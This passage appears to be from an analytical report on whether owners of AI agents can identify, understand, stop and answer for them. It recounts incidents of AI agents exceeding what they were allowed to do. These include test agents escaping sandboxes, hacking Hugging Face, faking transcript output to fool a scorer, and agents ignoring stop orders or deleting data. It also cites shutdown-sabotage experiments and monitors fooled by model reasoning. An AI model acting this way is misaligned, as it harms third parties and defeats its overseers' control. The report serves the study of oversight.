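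On average, a customer would have had to contact 12 providers in the international sample, and about 11 in a separate US sample, to be offered an untraceable company. American providers seldom replied, but 41.5% of those that did asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% internationally. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries.

Ten years later, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reported a second round of about 5,400 emails. Offers that required no documents had risen from 8.7% to 10% of emails, and fully compliant replies had fallen from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different pools of providers, so the change may mean little, but there was no sign that a decade of stricter rules had helped. Public registers of beneficial owners had spread, but they didn't require proof, and the British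 one listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, as an owner.

As part of the same research programme, Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and used them to request accounts from all the world's internationally connected banks (*Banking bad?*, 2024). Findley, Gullo and colleagues report that the banks, like the company providers, gave remarkably little weight to how risky the customer looked.

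These experiments measured whether anyone asked for documents, which is easier than finding out who is in control. Tomas could have sent a certified copy of his passport, and the provider would have counted as fully compliant. Some firms also provide nominee directors and shareholders for a fee. One American provider told a fictitious customer that a working Florida company would need a local person to put their name on it, for at least $5,000 a month.

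### When no human is in control

Under the FATF's standards, a bank identifies a company's beneficial owner in up to three steps. It first looks for people with a controlling share of the ownership, often taken to mean more than 25%. If it finds none, or doubts that they are the beneficial owners, it looks for anyone who controls the company by other means. If it still finds nobody, it records the senior manager.

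These steps suit the case of a straw owner, where a hidden human is in charge and the difficulty is getting evidence. They also lead to the right person when an absent owner holds all the shares in the company that runs an agent. But the bank can stop searching once it establishes ownership, so it never has to find out whether that person pays any attention to the agent.

In the fund with 4,000 token holders, perhaps nobody has more than 25%. A bank that took the second step seriously would ask who has the developer's administrator password, and might find someone who actually controls the fund. The same step could also identify the founder of a memberless company who resigned but kept the ability to change its software. Oxford Law Blogs warned in 2016 that programmers might be the only people with meaningful influence over such companies, and that company law did little or nothing to address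 them. A rule about control "by other means" at least gives a bank a reason to ask about them.

If the founder really has given up control, only the last step remains, and the bank records the name of a manager. A memberless company could hire a manager who signs forms and leaves every decision to the software. The bank would then have recorded a nominal principal while fully complying with the rules. Even a sincere manager could end up in this position. The Oxford post also warned that useful systems could make managers complacent, leaving the software in charge in practice.

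The test was designed to choose between humans, such as the cleaner who holds the shares and the businessman who gives her orders. It works less well when the choice is between a human and software. A figurehead passes if formal authority is enough, but a bank that insists on someone who actually makes the decisions may find nobody. That would still be useful to know, because the bank could refuse to open an account. But a company that keeps its money in a self-held crypto wallet doesn't need a bank account.

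## Can the owner understand what the agent is doing?

An owner can be attentive and fully in charge of an agent and still not know what it is doing. The agent may take more actions than anyone has time to review. Even after reading them, the owner may be unable to tell harmless actions from harmful ones, or the record may show what the agent did but not why. In July 2026, OpenAI had all of these problems with agents it had built itself.

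### More actions than a person can read

In an attack that lasted from 9 to 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took 17,600 actions. Reading these at 30 seconds each would take about 147 hours, or more than 18 eight-hour working days. Most of the actions failed, so most of that time would go to reading commands that achieved nothing.

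The same calculation applies to small jobs. Suppose Ines's shopping agent takes 90 steps to fill a weekly basket, counting searches, price comparisons and substitutions. Reading them at the same speed would take her 45 minutes, long enough to do the shopping herself. An owner who saves time by using an agent therefore nearly always leaves some of its steps unread.

Hugging Face used AI to read the log, which took hours instead of the usual days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff already knew there had been a break-in, whereas Anthropic had to search its records without knowing whether there was anything to find. After OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents were responsible for the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of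 those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during exercises that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic found all three incidents within two days of starting to look, and the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing.

That review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, in a set of transcripts that its AI-driven search had overlooked. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, and no others as serious. A person spending 30 seconds on each of the 9.2 million would need about 38 years of full-time work.

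Some harmful actions are also too ordinary to stand out. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The false tip went undetected for about two months. Anthropic told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*). Nobody at Anthropic had chosen the page or the task, so nobody had a particular reason to look for a message to the police. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

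### How OpenAI missed its own agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and kept the agents in isolated environments without direct internet access. But the agents could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. They exploited flaws in that service to get out of their environments, and used it to leave messages for one another.

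Many of the agents were stuck. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI, counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

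The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account for the public, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking other agents for a missing file. | |
| Late May | Some reached the internet through the software service. | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
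| 26–27 June | They gained administrator access to the service. | An alert led responders to the test. On-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy use knocked the service out. | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. |
| 8 July | They got back online and set up a new message board. | |
| 11–13 July | They broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. | |
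| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | They took over an OpenAI research cluster. | An alert led staff to begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | | Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask about an attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. Two days later, the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network triggered an alert, so OpenAI might have taken longer to discover their role in the attack if they had stopped after leaving Hugging Face.

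OpenAI had received pieces of the story much earlier, but different people held them. A team had seen the message board in May, yet the leaders of the July response did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Together, the pieces were enough to cause alarm, but apparently nobody at the company had combined them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had described a similar gap among well-meaning programmers and commanders.

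Hugging Face had even less information. It could see that autonomous agents were behind the attack, but it did not know which model they used, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open one without restrictions. The agents logged in with credentials that real Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, sent traffic through a computing environment that another company's customer was renting, and stored material in a stranger's account on a third service. Tracing any of those accounts to its registered holder would have led to an innocent person or company.

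Hugging Face's evidence contained clues to the real owner, including the network name of OpenAI's software service. The companies made the connection only after OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. The matching records that Chocron and colleagues want vendors to search existed in this case, but for a week after the attack nobody knew to compare them.

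### Actions the owner cannot judge

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders worked out from the records that agents in the test were using the software service as a message board and as a route into the network. They misjudged how serious this was, so more time to read the records would not have helped them much. Most owners will know far less about their agents' work than these responders did.

Suppose Ines's agent is ordering coffee for her and asks her to approve "storing a reusable payment credential with this merchant". She wants the coffee, so she taps yes. A payments specialist would ask whether the shop could now charge her again without her approval. Ines has read and approved the action, but she doesn't know enough to ask that question. A longer explanation might help, but it would take longer to read.

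Agents that communicate with one another can be even harder to follow. The messages on the OpenAI board were long strings of capital letters, abbreviations and invented names. Even METR's researchers, who evaluate AI agents professionally, found them difficult to interpret without a lot of context.

Hugging Face's staff had the expertise, but had trouble getting help from AI. They first sent the attackers' commands to leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell investigators from attackers. The staff then ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. A small business in the same position probably wouldn't have the equipment to run one or know that this was an option.

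### Records that do not explain why

A log normally lists what an agent did. Many models also write out their reasoning (the chain of thought) as they work, and a developer can keep that text with the log, though either record can be wrong.

METR found that agents in the OpenAI incident had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained output faked in this way. In the reasoning METR examined, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and showed no sign of trying to fool people. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different copies of the records, in which case an owner would need to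 know which copy to trust.

The organisations also explain the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI describes agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many already had the answer to their task but believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's public account also describes this belief, but says it was mistaken because OpenAI's version of the test did not check for this. Nobody would have guessed this motive from the test's actual rules, and investigators could reconstruct it only because they had the agents' reasoning as well as their actions.

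That reasoning can also mislead. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and 15 real systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted these statements and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the model's goals and values. It later withdrew that judgement and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

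A set of experiments changed Anthropic's mind. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognised a company as real but attacked it, assuming it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

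These experiments come close to testing Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because they show whether a model acts differently when the reasons change. Anthropic could run them only because it had the models. METR could not query the main model in the OpenAI incident because OpenAI had locked it away. Ines has neither the model nor its full reasoning, so she would have to take the agent's explanation of the leather boots largely on trust.

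### How closely ordinary users look

Some of the best evidence on everyday supervision comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it asks permission before actions such as changing a file or running a command. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests.

That figure is hard to interpret by itself. If nearly all the requests were harmless, a person who read every one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. A better test would include some harmful requests and count how many people refused. But a person who has just approved thirteen reasonable requests in a row has little reason to read the fourteenth carefully.

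As they gain experience, many users let the agent act without asking permission for each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used this "full auto-approve" in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the share was above 40%.

The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work from the user's instruction until the agent stops.) Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and the change may be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show how many serious mistakes they missed.

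The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in October 2025 and over 45 minutes in January 2026. These users were mostly writing software, so they could often read what the agent produced and run it to see whether it worked. Owners whose agents trade cryptocurrency or negotiate with suppliers may find the work harder to check, and there seem to be no comparable figures for them.

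### Judging results, samples or summaries

An owner could supervise an agent without reading everything it does, just as a restaurant owner supervises staff by tasting the food, looking at the accounts and dropping in on a busy night. The agent's owner could judge its results, check a sample of its actions or ask another AI for a summary.

Checking the results is enough when the owner can see them in time, can tell good from bad, and bears most of the harm from a mistake. Grocery orders often meet these conditions. If the wrong biscuits arrive, Ines sees them that evening and has lost two euros. OpenAI's test did not meet them. Its result was a score, which the agents' attempts to cheat did not improve, so an owner who checked only the scores would have seen no sign of the attack. The attack harmed another company, which did not know whom to complain to.

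Sampling works well for common mistakes but badly for rare and serious ones. If one in twenty of Ines's orders is wrong, checking 59 at random gives her a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad order. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. Someone who read a random 1% of those runs, about 1,400, would have had roughly a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000.

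An owner is more likely to catch a problem by choosing what to check, such as the first payment to any new seller. This helps only with dangers the owner has thought of. For example, Anthropic tested its models extensively before release, but never on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting clues about whether it was real.

AI-written summaries deal with the volume. METR's researchers used about $400,000 worth of AI computing in six days to investigate the large OpenAI incident, and said they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without it. But their AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, and the researchers could check only part of this output. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

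The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that they were lying, but was not confident it would have noticed if they were.

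Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested its monitors on its own incidents. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's statements that the environment was simulated. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the outputs from that run one at a time, without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. An owner who relies on an AI reviewer might therefore do better to give it the raw results first and the agent's explanation later, if at all.

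Summaries are most useful when the owner can check the important claims against something the agent did not write. A summary of Ines's month could list every seller and total, which she could compare with her bank statement in a few minutes. But she would still have to judge whether the purchases made sense.

Monitoring can also run while the agent works, so a person only has to look when something seems wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them and alerts a human. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but was not running them on the ExploitGym tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have given staff a second chance, but they would still have needed to judge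 the alert better than they did on 27 June.

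## Can the owner stop the agent in time?

An owner who has noticed a problem and judged it correctly still has to stop the agent before it does more damage. The main ways are to tell the agent to stop, end the program it runs in, revoke its credentials, or freeze its money. The owner may not be able to do all of these, and each can leave something running.

### An expert who could not stop her own agent

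In February 2026, Summer Yue was using the AI agent OpenClaw to tidy her email. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, so her job is to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent ran on a Mac mini, and she messaged it from her phone. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to, and it began deleting emails anyway.

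Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post about the incident, with a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept running commands to clear out everything old. She had to run to the Mac mini and kill the processes by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

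Her instruction to wait for approval had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that the program had to compress the earlier conversation, and the instruction got lost.

The stop messages probably failed for a simpler reason, which is that they did not exactly match a command OpenClaw recognised. OpenClaw acts on certain stop commands itself, without leaving the decision to the model. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, shows that the list had contained only six words besides the command "/stop": stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The message had to consist of one of those words and nothing else, so "STOP OPENCLAW" would not have worked, though "Stop" alone would have. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) show that version 2026.2.24, released shortly after Yue's post, recognised more phrases. All three of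 her orders are now on the list in OpenClaw's *FAQ*, though "wait" no longer is.

A longer list only helps owners who type something on it. By default, OpenClaw now passes any other message to the model as guidance for its next step. If Yue wrote "stop deleting my emails", the message would work only if the model followed it.

Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that a model can only produce a request, such as "delete this file", and an ordinary program carries it out, so someone who halts the program doesn't need the model's cooperation. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Those situations were artificial, and in a more realistic test that Perez also cites, resistance to shutdown was among the least common problems, at about 16%. Nothing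 in Yue's account suggests that her agent was trying to resist.

Agents can also obey too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's. OpenClaw can restrict commands to a list of approved senders, and the how-to site All Things How says the agent then ignores stop commands from anyone else. That keeps strangers out, but a husband or colleague who saw the inbox emptying would also be unable to stop the agent by message if they weren't on the list.

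### What each way of stopping leaves running

| Way of stopping | Who can do it | How fast it works | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the agent to stop | Anyone whose messages it accepts | Within seconds if the program recognises the command, otherwise only if the model complies | Background processes the agent has started |
| Ending its process | Whoever controls the machine, such as the owner or a hosting company | Within seconds for someone at the keyboard | Copies on other machines, and jobs it has scheduled elsewhere |
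| Revoking its credentials | The service that issued them, or an owner with access to the account | As soon as the service refuses them | The agent, with any other credentials it has or can find |
| Freezing its money | The bank, card issuer or wallet company | As soon as that company acts | Anything the agent can do for free |

Yue was close enough to run to the Mac mini, but an owner whose agent runs on a rented server needs a working login or help from the hosting company. Even an owner at the machine can stop the wrong thing. OpenClaw's chat command ends the current session and any sub-agents started from it, while a separate command shuts down the whole program. For background processes, the FAQ's advice is to ask the agent to kill them, which doesn't help much if the agent is no longer following instructions.

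Ending the program also doesn't cancel its scheduled tasks or the outstanding instructions it has already sent. Somebody has to cancel these one by one. Ines's app, for example, paused her agent but left three subscriptions running. Perez compares the problem to shutting down a chemical plant, which operators have to do in a set order because cutting the power can leave a reaction running.

Revoking an agent's credentials is useful when nobody can reach the machine it runs on. The most important credential may be the one for its AI model, since the agent can't choose its next step without a model. The vendor can cut off that access, but the operator of MJ Rathbun used several vendors, so losing one might not have stopped the agent. The owner also needs to know which credentials to cancel, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face used some that belonged to strangers.

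If the agent pays from a self-held crypto wallet, there may be no company that can freeze it. An owner who kept a copy of the key can move the money to another wallet if the agent hasn't already spent it.

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which seems to be the latest edition, suggests that many owners can't count on even a basic stop function. Staufer and colleagues found no documented stop option for four autonomous products: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Users of five of the 30 products could not easily intervene once a task had started. The conference version, published in June 2026, gives the same stop figures.

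Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Many of these involved deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, so the figure doesn't estimate how often owners fail to stop their agents. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, cases of informational and economic harm mostly lacked someone with the authority to order it, while cases involving agentic systems usually lacked the technical means.

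### What a delay costs

The amount an agent loses before it stops depends on how fast it loses money and on the time needed to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent, and carry out that decision.

> Loss before the stop = rate of loss × (detection time + decision time + execution time), up to any cap

Suppose a faulty agent makes a $20 purchase every two seconds, and stopping it takes 45 minutes, about as long as a faulty trading program ran at the American firm Knight Capital in 2012. The agent would make 1,350 purchases, for a loss of $27,000. If the owner had set a cap of $500 a day, the agent would have reached it after 25 purchases, in under a minute, and lost no more that day, even if nobody was watching.

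Without a cap, it matters how the 45 minutes were spent. Say the owner took 35 minutes to notice, eight to decide and two to carry out the stop. A stop button that worked instantly would save two minutes, or $1,200, while an alert that reached the owner after five minutes would save 30 minutes, or $18,000.

Yue had noticed something by 6:00 and was giving orders by 6:01, so nearly all the remaining time went on getting them carried out. A working stop button would have prevented most of her delay. OpenAI staff instead lost three weeks by deciding in June to let the test continue.

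Slow or wrong decisions are common even among trained people with clear authority. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach becomes unstable, but aviation research cited by Perez found that they do so only about 3% of the time. An agent's owner usually has less training and no rule for when to stop the agent. The decision is harder still when the platform can only stop all agents at once. A company with 40 agents then has to decide whether one suspicious invoice justifies stopping all 40.

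### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The formula assumes that losses build up over time, but some agents do all their damage in one action. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages bookings for car-rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the date as 24 April 2026.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent that was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live customer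 data and its backups.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but by then stopping the agent would not have helped. The next morning, rental customers arrived to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane's staff restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane argues that such instructions are only advice to the model, and that the services an agent uses have to enforce the limits. Yue's lost instruction supports this argument. So does an earlier case Crane mentions, in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands.

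Crane had complained that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replying that narrower tokens existed but admitting that the creation process didn't make it obvious which kind to pick, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required. The token in this case, which PocketOS had created to manage web addresses, could delete everything in the account.

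Abdelwahab also reports that a person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The agent used Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Tom's Hardware confirmed that Railway also recovered the lost data, so the lasting damage was much smaller than Crane feared when writing the post.

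A delay like this gives the owner two days to notice, decide and act before the loss becomes permanent. It could also work for some payments. A wallet might hold any large transfer to a new recipient for a day, which would inconvenience someone buying a concert ticket but be acceptable for most supplier invoices.

### Limits that a payment system can enforce

A spending limit works best when the bank or wallet applies it. If Ines types "never spend more than €400" into a chat, the agent may lose the instruction, as Yue's did. A limit set with her card issuer would still block a larger payment.

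Payment systems can cap the amount, set an expiry date, restrict which sellers the agent may pay, and let the owner revoke its permission. AP2's mandates already include a maximum price, a list of shops and an end date. Agent Community's *The Era of Autonomous Execution* (2026), a newsletter, reports that a new Stripe integration for agents has a built-in cap of $100 a month. The faulty agent that spends $20 every two seconds would reach that cap in about ten seconds and couldn't spend more until the next month.

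The type of spending cap has to suit the fault. A limit of $50 per payment would allow all of those $20 purchases, whereas a daily cap would stop them once they reached the limit. But a daily cap resets each day, so a $500 cap allows a loss of $15,000 if the owner of the faulty agent doesn't check it for 30 days. An overall budget or an expiry date after the first week would prevent this.

Expiry is especially useful when the owner is absent, because the agent loses its permission unless somebody renews it. Revocation, by contrast, does nothing until somebody notices a problem, and it only affects later payments. If Ines revokes the mandate on Friday, that doesn't undo the agent's purchase of leather boots on Thursday.

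Spending limits can also block purchases the owner wants. A baker who caps flour orders at €500 may need €700 worth before Easter. If she raises the cap whenever the agent reaches it, raising it becomes another request she approves out of habit. And a cap doesn't stop bad purchases that fall within it. Ines's agent stayed within its monthly limit while shopping for seven people.

### Where payment limits stop working

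On 22 February 2026, an experimental trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of the cryptocurrency LOBSTAR. Its creator was publicly known to be Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. Someone on the social network X had asked the agent for 4 SOL, another cryptocurrency, to pay for an uncle's medical treatment. HodlFM, a crypto news site, reports that at 4:32 pm UTC the agent sent 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens, about 5% of the total supply.

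HodlFM values the transfer at about $442,000, compared with roughly $250,000 in Sikder's *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (2026). HodlFM reports that the recipient immediately sold the tokens for a little over $40,000. A sale that large drives down the price of a small currency, so both valuations probably overstate what the owner could have got for the tokens.

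The cause is also uncertain. ForkLog reports one X user's theory that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and misread a number by a factor of a thousand. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) attributes the loss to a crash that erased the agent's knowledge of its existing balance, so it mistook everything in the wallet for a recent purchase. Under either explanation, a wallet that refused transfers above 100,000 tokens would have prevented the loss.

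Without such a limit, an owner who was watching could have done little, because the whole loss came in one transfer. A card issuer can sometimes reverse a payment, but once a blockchain transfer is complete, getting the tokens back generally depends on the recipient. The agent also kept running, and ForkLog reports that in the following hours it set people tasks, such as throwing a stone into a river, and sent some of them tokens worth $500.

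When an owner funds an agent's wallet in advance, the balance acts as a crude cap on losses. An owner who puts in $50 can't lose more than $50 from it, and no bank has to enforce the limit. But the cap rises if the agent earns money, so a trading agent that turns $50 into $5,000 can then lose $5,000.

An agent can get around a spending cap by creating sub-agents with their own wallets. If it creates ten, each with a limit of $500 a day, together they can spend $5,000 a day without any of them exceeding its limit. Freezing the first agent's wallet doesn't freeze theirs. The owner needs either one limit that covers the whole group or a list of permitted recipients that stops the agent from funding new wallets.

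Spending limits can't stop harm that costs nothing. Deleting Yue's emails and PocketOS's database required no payment, and neither did publishing an attack on Scott Shambaugh or sending a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The equivalent safeguard for these actions is to limit what the agent's credentials allow. PocketOS's token only had to manage web addresses, so it didn't need the power to delete data. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which an agent could have made with read-only access to her inbox.

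## When is an owner liable without having supervised the agent?

An owner may have to pay for what an agent did even if they didn't see it happen and couldn't have stopped it. This is normal for purchases, because legislators have been writing rules for contracts made by unattended machines since the 1990s. For harm to other people, liability depends on which legal rule the victim can use. Most of the law below is American, and courts have applied little of it to AI agents so far.

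### Purchases nobody reviewed

Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters explain in their official comment that this includes acts of the person's "electronic agent", which they describe as a tool. In one of their examples, a computer is programmed to order goods when stock runs low, and its orders belong to the owner just as if an employee had typed them.

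Under Section 14, an owner can be bound by an order without knowing about it. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Sec. 325L.14* (2025), two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions, and an agent can also form one with a human. A contract normally requires an intention to be bound, and the drafters found that intention in the programming and use of the machine. They were thinking mainly of software that follows fixed rules, but they foresaw autonomous programs and expected courts to extend the definition of "electronic agent" to cover them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, today's shopping agents can probably make binding purchases for their users.

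If Ines lived in Minnesota, she would therefore probably owe the price of the leather boots. When a buyer's own agent makes an error, the ordinary law of mistake applies, and a court is most likely to release the buyer if the seller had reason to know something was wrong. A shop that received a valid mandate listing leather boots had no such reason. UETA's right to cancel covers a human's error in dealing with somebody else's machine, such as typing 100 instead of 10 on a shop's automated website. The buyer can cancel if the website gave them no chance to correct the error and they act promptly, return the goods and have not benefited from them.

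The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), a template for national legislation from the United Nations commission on trade law, is explicitly meant to cover software whose output is unpredictable. The parties can agree on how to attribute an agent's actions. If they haven't, the law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to carry it out. The accompanying guide lists facts that help identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person doesn't have to know about the system's individual operations, and a surprising outcome is not enough to avoid attribution.

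UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Attributing the order to Ines makes her the buyer, but other law determines the legal consequences. A consumer statute might still let her return the boots, and she might also have a claim against the company behind the app.

Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If a baker's agent orders 4,000 sacks of flour from a miller who has sold her 40 a month for years, the miller should probably realise that something has gone wrong. If the agent orders 60, he has no reason to suspect a mistake, and she has to pay for them.

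Deciding what a party knew is harder when both sides use software. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange allowed a customer's trading program to sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. The court looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not set out to exploit such a mistake, and held that the exchange had broken its contract. That program always gave the same output for the same input. A programmer's state of mind is less informative about an agent that works out its own steps, and UNCITRAL left this question to judges.

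### What the bank has to refund

Ines may not be able to get her money back from the bank. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The bank bears most of the loss from an unauthorised transfer, meaning one that somebody else started without actual authority and that brought the consumer no benefit. But if the consumer gave someone the card or code, that person's transfers count as unauthorised only after the consumer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission, according to the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR). Until then, under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable even if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, goes beyond what the consumer allowed.

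Notice to the bank therefore matters. Suppose that on Friday Ines tells the app to stop, but the agent spends $90 on Saturday. On Monday she tells her bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorised, but another $150 leaves her account on Tuesday. If the exception applies to agents, she is liable for the $90 and the bank for the $150.

A theft victim gets much better protection. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out the limits for a lost or stolen card:

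- The consumer loses at most $50 by reporting it within two business days of discovering the loss.
- After that, the limit is generally $500.
- The consumer may have to bear the whole of any transfer made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised one, if an earlier report would have prevented it.

The bank can't raise these limits even if the consumer was careless. Someone who writes a PIN on a debit card and loses $3,000 to a thief can therefore recover $2,950 by reporting the theft quickly, while someone whose agent ignores careful instructions and spends $3,000 may recover nothing.

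Lawyers disagree about how firmly this applies to software. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) treats it as largely settled that users who hand their credentials to a third party, human or AI, are responsible for what follows unless they have told the bank they have revoked access or the bank broke its own security procedures. Goldberg and Lynham (2026) more cautiously write that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes in *Agentic AI Payments*, a white paper produced with the Consumer Bankers Association. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns banks that AI purchases could dramatically increase what they have to refund.

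The wording allows this disagreement. The exception concerns a "person" who received access, and *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, from the US consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), limits that word to human beings and organisations, so it doesn't cover an agent. A bank could reply that Ines gave her card to the company behind the app, or that the agent is only her tool, so she made the transfer herself. She would pay in both cases. She also received the boots, which makes it hard to argue that the transfer brought her no benefit. Her claim would be much stronger if a criminal had hijacked the agent and sent himself the money, because she would have given him no access and received nothing in return.

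Goodwin sees a greater risk in disputes between users and the platforms that start payments for them. Ines's argument that her agent ignored her request for non-leather boots is probably better directed at the platform than at her bank.

### Negligence

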